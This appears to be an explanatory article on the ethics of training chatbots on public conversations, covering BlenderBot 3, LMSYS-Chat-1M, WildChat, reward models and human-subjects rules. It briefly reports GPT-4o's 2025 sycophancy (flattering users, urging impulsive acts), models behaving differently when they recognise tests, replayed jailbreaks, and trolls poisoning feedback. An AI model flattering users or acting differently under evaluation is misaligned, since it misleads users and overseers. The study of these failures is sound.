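# Research ethics of collecting alignment data from members of the public

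## Why AI developers collect conversations from the public

Companies and universities that build chatbots record what people type and use the records to train later versions. Suppose a woman accepts the terms of use of a free experimental chatbot, asks it a question about her medicine and clicks a thumbs-down button on the answer. The developer later trains a new model on the conversation, then publishes the conversation, without her name, in a dataset that anyone can download. If a hospital or a psychology department had gathered the same information for a study, she would usually count as a research subject, and a committee would have checked the plan beforehand. It is much less clear whether she is a research subject here and, if she is, what the developer owes her.

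Alignment data consists of the conversations, ratings and corrections that developers use to train or test a model to be helpful and safe. Some developers collect it through a public demo, a chatbot they open to anyone online partly so that they can study the conversations or train on them. Meta put one such demo, BlenderBot 3, online in August 2022. Members of the public who use a chatbot for their own reasons and aren't paid for the data they produce are called organic users.

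### How a conversation trains a model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and it replies that the combination is perfectly safe. This is a bad answer because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these drugs. She clicks thumbs down and types that her pharmacist warned her against it. The developer now has a chat log containing the text, her rating, and metadata such as the time and her rough location.

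The developer turns the log into a labeled example consisting of her question, the chatbot's reply and the label "bad". One example is of little use, but with many thousands the developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate a reply that nobody has rated.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used logs of the public's conversations with its chatbot BlenderBot 3. Meta trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the public, and tested it on messages that three paid annotators had unanimously called good or bad. The model agreed with the annotators 80.7% of the time. A reward model trained on 22,928 ratings by crowdworkers (people paid through an online platform to write, rate or label data) agreed 88.8% of the time. Combining the two sources,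 after removing users whose clicks looked unreliable or malicious, raised agreement to 89.2%, less than half a percentage point above the result from crowdworkers' ratings alone. But the crowdworkers were rating the public's conversations, which Meta could not have bought in the same form.

A reward model is useful because people leave most replies unrated. Visitors to BlenderBot 3 rated fewer than one reply in twenty. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), one participant explained why they would judge the replies later: "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." A reward model can score the replies that people didn't rate, as well as new ones.

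In the last step, the chatbot answers the ibuprofen question again, perhaps several times. The reward model gives a low score to replies like the one the woman rejected and a higher score to a reply that sends her to her pharmacist. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in much the same way, except that OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness and safety. Xu and colleagues used a simpler technique that directly penalizes the wording of bad replies. In their final comparison, 94.4% of the retrained chatbot's replies counted as good, compared with 85.3% of its predecessor's.

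A click records what a user liked, which may differ from what was good for her. If the woman had hoped to hear that ibuprofen was fine, she might well have clicked thumbs up. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs ratings as an extra reward signal for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. A small group of customers had tried it before launch and seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, and concluded that the ratings, together with other changes, had probably amplified this behavior.

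More recent methods can do without the button. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and classified about 26.5% of the users' messages as second attempts that carried some feedback. The remark about the pharmacist would be one. Their method has a model rewrite the failed reply in the light of such a remark, which yields a pair: a preferred reply y⁺ (the rewrite) and a rejected reply y⁻ (the original). Training then raises the quantity

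log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x,p)/π₀(y⁺|x,p) − log π(y⁻|x,p)/π₀(y⁻|x,p) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets how strongly the preference counts, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and x is the conversation so far. Training makes the model favor the rewrite over the original by a wider margin than it did at the start. The symbol p is a written profile of the user that a language model creates from her earlier chats. It might record, for instance, that she likes answers with statistics. With this profile, the training material includes a description of the user as well as her words.

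*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that uses no ratings or reward models. A model often corrects itself once it has the user's follow-up message, and the method trains the model on the difference that message makes. Users can therefore supply feedback without ever rating a response.

### What paid workers miss

Xu and colleagues argue that people whom developers hire to chat pick different topics from people who come on their own, so a system trained only on hired conversation may be unsafe in real use. Their most striking evidence comes from BlenderBot 3's safety filter, which replaced unsafe replies with a stock phrase. On messages from the public demo, the filter scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that falls when a filter misses unsafe messages or flags harmless ones. After retraining with labeled messages from the demo, it scored 98. Its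 scores on three older test sets barely changed, and on a fourth, which crowdworkers had written to be difficult, its score fell from 86 to 79.

The jump from 51 to 98 probably overstates the gap between paid and organic conversation. The old filter had been running during the demo, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed, which biased the test against it. The direction of the result is still believable, and other measurements support it. Jin and colleagues compared how varied the requests were in WildChat and in two datasets that annotators had rated. On a scale where higher means more varied, WildChat scored 0.865 and the others scored 0.751 and 0.848, though the second difference is small.

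The prompts used in AI safety tests can differ greatly from what people ask chatbots. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two standard sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This shows that the tests look unlike ordinary use, but they could still closely resemble real attacks, as the paper points out. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to check against.

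AI developers now also use real conversations to test models. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation. As The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains, researchers keep a real conversation unchanged and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They can then look for new kinds of misbehavior and estimate how often each will occur after launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives another reason to use real traffic: it lacks most of the cues that could help a model recognize a test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. In separate work, OpenAI had AI systems search millions of conversations for failures. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. Some of the failures seemed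 to have escaped the users' notice, so complaints would not have revealed them.

All this makes a good case for learning from real use, but it does not establish the terms on which developers may do so. Their need for realistic data conflicts with their duty to ask permission. When OpenAI tested five of its models on roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations, its researchers cautioned that people who share their chats voluntarily may leave out the sensitive ones. If they are right, a dataset collected with permission will have the least data on the conversations where failures could do the most harm, which are also the ones people have most reason to keep private.

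### Four groups of people

Developers get alignment data from crowdworkers, recruited study participants, users of research demos and customers of commercial products, and they deal with each group on different terms.

Crowdworkers take short paid jobs on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) argues that a crowdworker who labels text for a training set does work the researchers could have done themselves, and so resembles an assistant more than a research subject. That argument fails when the researchers are studying the workers, for example to find out which instructions lead them to do the best work.

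Researchers tell recruited participants about a particular study before they join it. Behrooz and colleagues at Meta had 40 people chat with the deployed version of BlenderBot 3 for 10 to 20 minutes and then interviewed them. Each participant signed a consent form and received $100 for a 90-minute session. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed a similar procedure in a trial on loneliness and emotional dependence, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They obtained approval from an ethics committee, asked for explicit consent to use the conversations and paid $100 to those who finished. OpenAI also removed names and other identifying details that participants had accidentally revealed before it gave the data to MIT.

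Members of the public who visited the BlenderBot 3 website used the same chatbot as Meta's 40 participants, in much the same way, but Meta had approached them differently. The visitors accepted terms and conditions that allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research, and they received no payment.

Customers use a commercial product for their own purposes, and their use produces data as a by-product. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people with a personal account for the chatbot Claude choose whether the company may train on their chats. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and for 30 days if they refuse. The policy does not cover business, government and education services, so it may apply to an employee's chats at home but not at work. Rating a response can share more than a customer might expect. According to Anthropic's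 *Is my data used for model training*, when a customer clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may use it for research, for studying user behavior and for training. If the woman with the ibuprofen question had mentioned her diagnosis ten messages before she rated the answer, the stored conversation would include it.

### The principles of research ethics

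The protections for recruited participants came largely from responses to abuses in medical research. During the Second World War, doctors experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps, and the Nuremberg trials produced a first code for judging such research. The best-known American case began in 1932, when the US Public Health Service set out to record how untreated syphilis develops. *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that the study enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not obtain their informed consent. By 1943 penicillin had become the treatment of choice, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press had exposed it and an official panel had judged it "ethically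 unjustified".

Two years later Congress set up a national commission to identify the principles that research on people should follow. *The Belmont Report*, the commission's report of April 1979, set out three principles that are still the basis of US research ethics.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice, it requires informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by someone who has and understands the relevant information.

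Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing the benefits of research, and minimizing its risks. The commission recognized that these aims can conflict, since "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and learning this may expose people to risk. A developer who opens an imperfect chatbot to the public to find its failures is making the same argument. The commission accepted it only if researchers limit risks to those the study needs, consider whether they need human subjects at all, and protect subjects' rights even when society stands to gain.

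Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The men at Tuskegee were poor and rural, while syphilis affects every part of the population. The commission warned against choosing subjects merely because they are easy to reach or to manipulate. Visitors to a free chatbot are easy to reach, but many of them will later use the improved product, so they are more likely to benefit from the research than the subjects in the historical cases were.

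In the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB, applies these principles to particular studies. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the federal regulation on research with human subjects, sets out how IRBs work. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project take no part in reviewing it. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Before approving a study, it must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the arrangements for consent and privacy are adequate. The regulation tells boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge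 gained, so an IRB reviewing a chatbot demo would weigh the risks to the people chatting but not the long-range effects of making chatbots more persuasive.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that AI and large stores of health data have again raised questions about the regulation's protections. These protections fit a chatbot demo badly because it is a product, an experiment and a data source at once. The Belmont commission separated practice, which aims solely at the good of a patient or client, from research, which aims at general knowledge. Someone who asks a demo about ibuprofen wants help, as a patient does. The demo's makers have other aims too, and Behrooz and colleagues list the usual ones: showing off a new model, acquiring chat logs and ratings, finding safety failures, and running trials in which different users get different versions. The commission called for review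 of mixed cases with "any element of research", but it had medicine and psychology in mind and expressly declined to set policy for "social experimentation". Review is also difficult because of when the research questions are chosen. A medical researcher normally states the question before collecting the data, but Kaushik and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often collect first, decide later what to ask, and release the data for others to ask something else. A board that reviewed a demo before launch could not know those later questions. Jin and colleagues, for example, used the WildChat logs to write profiles of the users.

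## Three public chatbots that collected and released conversations

In 2022 and 2023, three research teams put chatbots online for the public, recorded the conversations and later published them. Meta ran BlenderBot 3. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and four other institutions ran the LMSYS site, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, ran WildChat with colleagues at three universities. Much better chatbots have since replaced these, but researchers were still using the LMSYS and WildChat conversations in 2026.

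### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 on August 5, 2022, as a free website for adults in the United States. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could search the internet and store conversations in a long-term memory. Meta placed advertisements to attract visitors, according to the project's web page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*. In its launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3*, the company called the demo "part of the research" and said it would share the conversations with other researchers.

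Meta recorded visitors' messages, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the reasons they picked from a list after a thumbs down, and any comments they typed. About 31% of visitors gave some feedback. Visitors could use an on-screen checkbox to keep a particular conversation out of the released data.

Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported that the chatbot turned offensive almost as soon as it opened and that Meta defended the launch. The publicity seems to have changed what people came to talk about. Xu and colleagues found far fewer hostile conversations in a small trial that Meta had run before the launch with visitors who came through advertisements. After the launch, many visitors wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. The data therefore partly reflects how Americans treated a Meta product that was in the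 news, which may differ from how they talk to chatbots in general.

Meta eventually gathered more than 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback, from people who had agreed to share them. Xu and colleagues report that around 70% of participants held "standard" conversations, while the other 30% were adversarial, meaning that they tested the chatbot's limits or sent it toxic messages. However, software classified conversations rather than participants, and it counted a conversation as adversarial if Meta's safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Two flags were enough in a conversation of average length, about 23 messages. In the part of the data that the researchers analyzed most closely, 60,128 of 227,637 conversations, or 26%, were classified as adversarial. A few persistent people could account for many of those, so the share of adversarial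 participants may have been smaller than 30%.

Crowdworkers judged 75% of the visitors' messages to be good in standard conversations, but only 45% in adversarial ones. Meta wanted to learn from both kinds of conversation because a chatbot has to handle hostile users too, but it didn't want the chatbot to learn bad behavior from them.

### Scoring users for trustworthiness

A visitor who wants to corrupt a chatbot can praise its worst replies. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to tell these "trolls" from honest "helpers". Nobody knows for certain which real users are lying, so the researchers simulated the trolls. They took messages already reliably labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. In the main test, half of these users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

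The scoring relies on a classifier, a model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. Ju and colleagues divided the labeled messages into batches, trained the classifier on all but one batch and had it predict the labels in the batch it had not seen. They repeated this until they had a prediction to set beside every label. Each label then receives a score for how well it fits the prediction:

f = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

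Here y is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and p is the probability of "unsafe" according to the classifier. One of their methods blends this score with g, the average of f over the same user's other labels:

score = αf + (1 − α)g

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the label counts compared with the user's record. The training data excludes labels that score below a chosen threshold.

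Suppose two users mark a message as safe, but the classifier gives it a 90% chance of being unsafe, so f is 0.1 for both. If the first user has a good record (g = 0.8) and the second a poor one (g = 0.2), then with α at 0.5 their scores are 0.45 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the first user's label and discard the second's.

When Ju and colleagues trained a model on all the labels, including the trolls', its error rate on a clean test was 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest. Checking each label separately reduced the error to 19%, and the blended score reduced it to 15%. The best result, 12%, came from a cruder method that discarded all data from users who disagreed with the classifier too often, then removed individual suspicious labels from everyone else. A filter with perfect information about the trolls would have reached 8%.

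The methods failed against trolls who write subtly unsafe messages and mark them all safe. Ju and colleagues think this behavior is realistic. With these trolls, the error rate was 21% without filtering, and the methods that used people's records raised it to between 28% and 38%. The best method also removed a lot of material it should have kept. In the main test, only 54% of what it discarded was material it was meant to catch.

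They also tried the blended score on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, and people's records again helped to identify poor messages. But this test covered visitors' messages, not their ratings of the chatbot, so the evidence that the method can catch dishonest ratings comes from the simulated trolls.

A low score means that a user disagrees with a classifier. A troll might disagree with it, but so might a sincere person who finds a joke demeaning when most people find it harmless. Such disagreements are common. When Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers about replies that visitors had marked inappropriate, the crowdworkers rated 46% of them good. Some of those visitors may have been trolls, but the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging conversation. Filtering users this way may give a developer cleaner data while giving less weight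 to people with unusual standards, whose views may be the ones a safety project most needs.

Meta used a simple version of the method on the real feedback, dropping every user whose ratings disagreed too often with a model's predictions. This made the reward model trained on the public's clicks 1.3 percentage points more accurate. For the final chatbot, Meta also did not use well-rated replies as good examples if they came from conversations with users who had produced unsafe ones.

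### What Meta trained and released

Meta could make little use of the conversations until it had sorted the good replies from the bad. Xu and colleagues first experimented on a small version of BlenderBot 3, using their reward model to grade the results. By this measure, the original small version produced good replies 83.3% of the time. Training it to imitate all the visitors' messages lowered the figure to 79.0%, while training it on the visitors' own ratings raised it to 85.1%. Training it on data in which the reward model had labeled every reply raised it the most, to 90.4%. This measure is generous, since the same reward model labeled the training data and graded the results.

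Crowdworkers rated replies from the full-size model, which Meta named BlenderBot 3x. They rated 88.7% of its replies good after the first round of training, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. The 213 conversations in the sample had all been harmless up to the reply being rated, so the gain may not carry over to hostile ones. Visitors to the website also preferred the new model, though by a smaller margin. They gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old model, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

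Meta released the conversations in 2023 with the visitors' ratings and written comments, and added crowdworkers' judgments of about 23,000 messages. The project page by Xu and colleagues explains how to load the data with ParlAI, Meta's free software for building chatbots, but names no license for the conversations. According to the index Ecosyste.ms, the software is under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. People had to apply for the 175-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, but the instructions for the conversations mention no application.

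Meta has since stopped work on the software. According to a notice on ParlAI's *General Discussions* page, the owner archived the code on November 3, 2023, and made it read-only. The conversations may still be available, but anyone who follows the original instructions in 2026 will be using this archived code.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M

The LMSYS site offered visitors 25 chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, free and without an account. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting dataset of one million conversations from April to August 2023. They argue that academic researchers badly needed such a dataset, because running a chatbot service is expensive and the companies that can afford it keep their users' conversations to themselves.

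Their own service used several thousand hours of computing on high-end graphics chips. Eleven organizations, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Samsung's IT services company, supported the project with gifts. The site also had other sponsors, including the venture capital firm a16z. Some of these backers develop chatbots. Zheng also held a doctoral fellowship from Meta, whose Llama model was on the site.

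Visitors could use the site in three ways. In single-model mode, they chose one chatbot and talked to it. In the battle mode of Chatbot Arena, the site picked two models at random, hid their names and showed their answers side by side, and visitors could vote for the better one. Because they didn't know which company's model had written each answer, a company's reputation couldn't sway their votes. An open version of the comparison let visitors choose the two models themselves. The team regularly published rankings of the models, partly to keep people coming back. Visitors to the arena received free answers and in return supplied conversations and judgments about the models.

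Each record in LMSYS-Chat-1M contains the text of a conversation, an identification number, the name of the model, the language and the output of an OpenAI tool that flags harmful content. The team held back the votes until it could check their quality, although it had already published 33,000 arena conversations with votes attached.

The dataset is less balanced than its number of models suggests. Nearly half of the conversations, 490,712, were with one version of Vicuna, a small model that the team built and made the site's default, while 7,304 were with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues counted 210,479 IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and treated each as a user, but one person can use several addresses and an office can share one. They believe most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. They also found clusters of near-identical messages that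 probably came from automated scripts, and left them in so that the data would reflect actual traffic.

The team tried to remove conversations that contained personal details but kept the unsafe ones, so that other researchers could study how chatbots respond to real people who ask for harmful material. Zheng and colleagues tried two such uses themselves. They trained a small version of Vicuna to recognize harmful messages, using 1,000 flagged examples from each of five categories along with some ordinary conversation. On a test of 110 messages, chosen because OpenAI's tool had missed the toxic ones, Vicuna's score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.71. The team also took 50 conversations in which visitors had tried to jailbreak a model (trick it into breaking its safety rules) and replayed them to six models. The tricks worked 16% of the time on the most resistant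 model, a version of Llama 2, and 74% on the least resistant, Alpaca.

The unsafe conversations were valuable, and both projects would have been much harder without them. But the people who typed those messages had the most reason to want them deleted, and the data's value to researchers doesn't make being recognized any less embarrassing.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether training on the data could help a model follow instructions. They trained one copy of a small Llama 2 model on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For a second copy, they used visitors' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models. On MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers out of 10, the original model scored 3.95, the first copy 6.03 and the second 5.86. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the open models' answers were still weak, and suggested that others keep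 the visitors' questions and have better models answer them again.

The team considered releasing more conversations every quarter if it could find sponsors and deal with the privacy problems. The original million are still in use, and the 2026 comparison of safety tests with real queries took its queries from them. The university project has since grown into a company, which may not handle visitors' conversations as the researchers did in 2023.

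### WildChat

Of the three projects, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered the most straightforward exchange, giving people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. From April 2023, the team ran two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. One used GPT-3.5 and the other used the more capable GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm that the team could publish their conversations. The team had to suspend GPT-4 access from July to October 2023 because of budget limits.

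Zhao and colleagues acknowledge funding from two programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsors research for the US military. This may matter because federal support is one way a study can come under the federal regulation on human subjects.

The service recorded more about its users than the LMSYS team published. Besides the text and time of each message, it logged the visitor's IP address and the details a browser sends to a website, such as its version and preferred languages. The service stored each exchange separately, so Zhao and colleagues had to match the text, addresses and browser details to assemble 2.7 million exchanges into 1,054,528 conversations. They set 14,743 aside for a benchmark called WildBench and released the other 1,039,785, which came from 204,736 IP addresses and ran to the end of April 2024.

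The published version includes the browser details and each visitor's country and state. It replaces the IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address, so readers can follow what looks like one person across conversations. The most common sources of conversations were the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%). The team had expected a technical audience, but in a sample of the English conversations, 62% of the opening requests were for help with writing, mostly creative writing, and only 7% were about programming.

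To test the data's value for training, Zhao and colleagues used conversations from the first three months to train a small Llama 2 model called WildLlama. It scored 6.35 on MT-bench, slightly ahead of Vicuna at 6.13 and Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 at 6.26, but well behind GPT-3.5 at 7.94. In direct comparisons with Vicuna, it won 31% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. It lost to Meta's chatbot more often than it won, despite its higher MT-bench score. Raw conversations from the public were enough to train a respectable small chatbot without any ratings, but OpenAI's models had written the replies, so WildLlama was largely learning to imitate those models.

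The Allen Institute continued to collect conversations. It released the first million under its own ImpACT license after its legal team had reviewed them. The later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, and Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) report that it carries the ODC-By license, a standard open license that mainly requires anyone who uses the data to credit the source. That version also covers 2023, so the terms on which others may use a conversation can change after it has ended.

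Hicke and Tomlinson examined who is in the data by comparing WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users as a whole resembled the heaviest Copilot users, and even those who came only a few times were unlike typical members of the public. Later in the data, the number of conversations jumped because somebody was sending large batches of requests built from the same template, for tasks such as translation or picking out names, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything after August 2024 from their main analysis. They warn that models and tests derived from WildChat may not suit the average chatbot user.

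This weakens the scientific case for public demos but doesn't defeat it. WildChat may be closer to ordinary use than conversations that developers pay for, but free GPT-4 access attracted particular kinds of users, and some of the traffic was automated. The automated traffic also creates an ethical problem. Someone who uses the chatbot to translate thousands of documents has clicked through the agreement, but the people who wrote the documents, or whose names appear in them, may never have heard of WildChat.

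### The projects side by side

| | BlenderBot 3 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Meta | UC Berkeley and four other institutions | Allen Institute for AI and three universities |
| Who paid | Meta | Donors and sponsors, mostly technology companies | DARPA, among others the paper may not list |
| Who could use it | Adults in the United States | Anyone, without an account | Anyone, without an account |
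| What users got | Chats with an experimental chatbot | Free use of 25 models | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Period | From August 2022 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024; later version to July 2025 |
| Conversations | Over 353,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785; later 4.8 million |
| IP addresses | Not published | 210,479 | 204,736 in the first full release |
| Published with the text | Ratings, reasons and comments | Model, language and harmful-content flags | Time, country, state, hashed IP address and browser details |
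| Result of training | 94.4% of replies good, up from 85.3% | Small moderation model close to GPT-4 | Small chatbot slightly ahead of Vicuna |
| Release | Public; project page names no license | Public download | ImpACT license; later version ODC-By |
| Position in 2026 | Meta archived the software in 2023 | Researchers still use the data | Researchers still use the data |

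## Whether the users of a public chatbot are human subjects

Researchers call the federal regulation on human subjects the Common Rule, because many agencies have adopted the same text. Whether it covers a woman who asked a free chatbot about ibuprofen depends on a few definitions in the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) issues guidance on the regulation. According to its training guide *What Is Human Subjects Research?*, researchers should ask in order whether an activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt.

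The rule applies mainly to institutions that accept federal money, so a company such as Meta may be free to ignore the answers. The answers still indicate whether its users would get the same protections as a university's research subjects.

### Research or product improvement

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that reads complaints to repair its own chatbot is learning about its product, but it is doing research if it sets out to discover whether feedback from the public trains better models than feedback from paid workers, and expects the answer to hold for other chatbots. BlenderBot 3 counts as research by this definition because Meta published comparisons of training methods. The LMSYS and WildChat projects also count, because their teams collected conversations largely for researchers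 to study.

A demo can be both a useful service and research, since under the regulation "some demonstration and service programs may include research activities".

Work on commercial products is harder to classify. When OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to the training of GPT-4o, it seems to have wanted a better ChatGPT. Its later account of what went wrong was useful to other developers, but the definition of research depends on the purpose of the work, which publishing a lesson afterwards doesn't change. OpenAI's deployment simulation looks more like research because it is a general method that the company described publicly. A customer who types a question can't tell whether her conversation will be used for a product update or a study, and the company may not know yet either.

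### Whether a chatbot's words count as the investigator's

A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information in the course of research. The investigator may either get the information through "intervention or interaction" with the person and then use, study or analyze it, or work with identifiable private information without any contact with them.

Interaction includes "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject". One could argue that visitors to BlenderBot 3 communicated only with a machine, not with a researcher at Meta. But someone who fills in an online survey also deals only with a machine, and Kaushik and colleagues treat surveys on Mechanical Turk as an example of interaction. A chatbot is further removed from its makers than a survey form, because nobody wrote its sentences in advance. Still, Meta put it in front of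 people to record how they responded, and Meta wrote the list of reasons that appeared after a thumbs down. If talking to a machine never counted as interaction, psychologists could avoid this part of the rule by having a chatbot conduct their interviews.

The link is weaker for WildChat, since OpenAI's models wrote the replies, but the WildChat team chose those models, built the website and asked visitors for their data. A researcher who later downloads the conversations does not interact with those visitors.

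Some demos also involve interventions, which include "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. The battle mode on the LMSYS site is a plausible example, because it assigned models to visitors at random. A clearer example would be a developer giving half its users a more flattering chatbot to study their reactions.

### Information about people and information from people

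A person who interacts with researchers is a human subject only if the researchers also obtain information about that person. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a study that measures patients' blood pressure to learn how a treatment works. The researchers want to learn about the disease in general, but each measurement is about a patient. When researchers pay a worker to mark the nouns and verbs in a newspaper article, the marks come from the worker but are about the article.

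Some crowdworkers are clearly subjects. In an earlier experiment, Kaushik and other colleagues paid one group of workers $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage, and another group the same plus $0.15 for every question that fooled a model. The researchers then compared the two groups' questions. This was a study of how workers behave under different instructions and pay. Another team asked each worker to write seven truths and seven lies, and analyzed how deception varied with age and gender.

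Labeling data for a training set is far more common, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that the workers who do it are an extension of the research team. They first compare two teams, one that hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a document's label and one that did the same kind of highlighting itself. They argue that people doing the same task should be classified the same way, so the researchers and crowdworkers are either all human subjects or all part of the research team.

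Symmetry can't settle which of these is right, so they add three considerations. Researchers who label their own data do not seem to be experimenting on themselves. The labels help build a study's materials and are not the evidence researchers analyze. Finally, if supplying information for research were enough to make someone a subject, every scientist who passed a measurement to a colleague would be one, which is absurd.

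They also answer an objection from employment law, where an employee and a contractor can do identical work but have different rights. They reply that such arrangements change what people are entitled to, but not whether an activity is work or research.

Others read the rule more broadly. According to Kaushik and colleagues, Shmueli and colleagues suggested in *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) that all crowdwork for machine learning is human-subjects research. Shmueli and colleagues also pointed out that one worker can play several roles in a single study, which makes it hard to separate information about the worker from information she merely provides.

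University boards disagree too. In early 2022 the IRB at Whittier College advised that interviews about "things, products, or policies" might fall outside the definition, and gave the example of asking students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University's IRB counted a project as human-subjects research, whatever the information was about, if the researchers would publish the data and would either interact with participants or have access to identifiable private information. A visitor who rates a chatbot's answer might therefore not be a subject under Whittier's advice, but would be one under Loyola's if the researchers planned to publish.

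Kaushik and colleagues have the better reading of the text, since Loyola's questions leave out the words "about whom". But under the broad reading, nobody has to separate the two kinds of information, which is a practical advantage. Separating them requires predicting how researchers will use the information, and the person best placed to predict this is often the one who would like to avoid a review. Some information is also of both kinds. When a worker marks a joke as offensive, the label describes the joke and reveals something about the worker's sensibilities.

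### Organic users and the argument from symmetry

The argument from symmetry applies only to tasks that the researchers could have done themselves. An engineer at Meta could rate a chatbot's reply as good or bad, so the argument may cover many of the public's ratings. It applies less well to the conversations, because organic users are valuable for being outside the team, and an engineer who pretended to be a worried patient would be no better a substitute for them than a paid worker is.

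This removes one reason for thinking that organic users aren't subjects, but it doesn't prove that they are. The distinction between information about a person and information from a person may still exclude many of them. For example, a request for a birthday poem can reveal very little about the person who typed it, even though a developer who trains on it is using text that came from her.

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes are closer to traditional research subjects than crowdworkers are. In the clear cases of human subjects research that Kaushik and colleagues describe, researchers treat people as a representative sample of some population. A developer who collects conversations to learn how the public talks to chatbots treats users in much the same way.

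The broader reading also looks less absurd when applied to organic users. A rule could treat visitors to a research demo as subjects without including the scientists who built it, because scientists join a project to do research, while visitors come for help or amusement.

Kaushik and colleagues want employment law and workplace safety rules to protect crowdworkers who aren't human subjects. A user of a public chatbot has no employer, so if she isn't a human subject, she has to rely on the terms of use and whatever privacy or consumer law applies to her.

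### Applying the test to BlenderBot 3

Whether visitors to Meta's chatbot were human subjects depends on how Meta used their data. It trained a reward model on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were about the chatbot's replies. If a paid annotator who rates replies isn't a subject, neither is a visitor who does the same. But when Xu and colleagues compared these clicks with crowdworkers' ratings, they were partly studying how reliably the public gives feedback. That comparison resembles the experiment on question writers, whom Kaushik and colleagues count as subjects.

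Meta also had crowdworkers grade the messages that visitors had written. If the grades had been used only to decide which messages a chatbot should imitate, they would have been information about text. But Xu and colleagues also described how people behaved, reporting how often visitors wrote good messages in friendly and hostile conversations and estimating what share of participants were adversarial.

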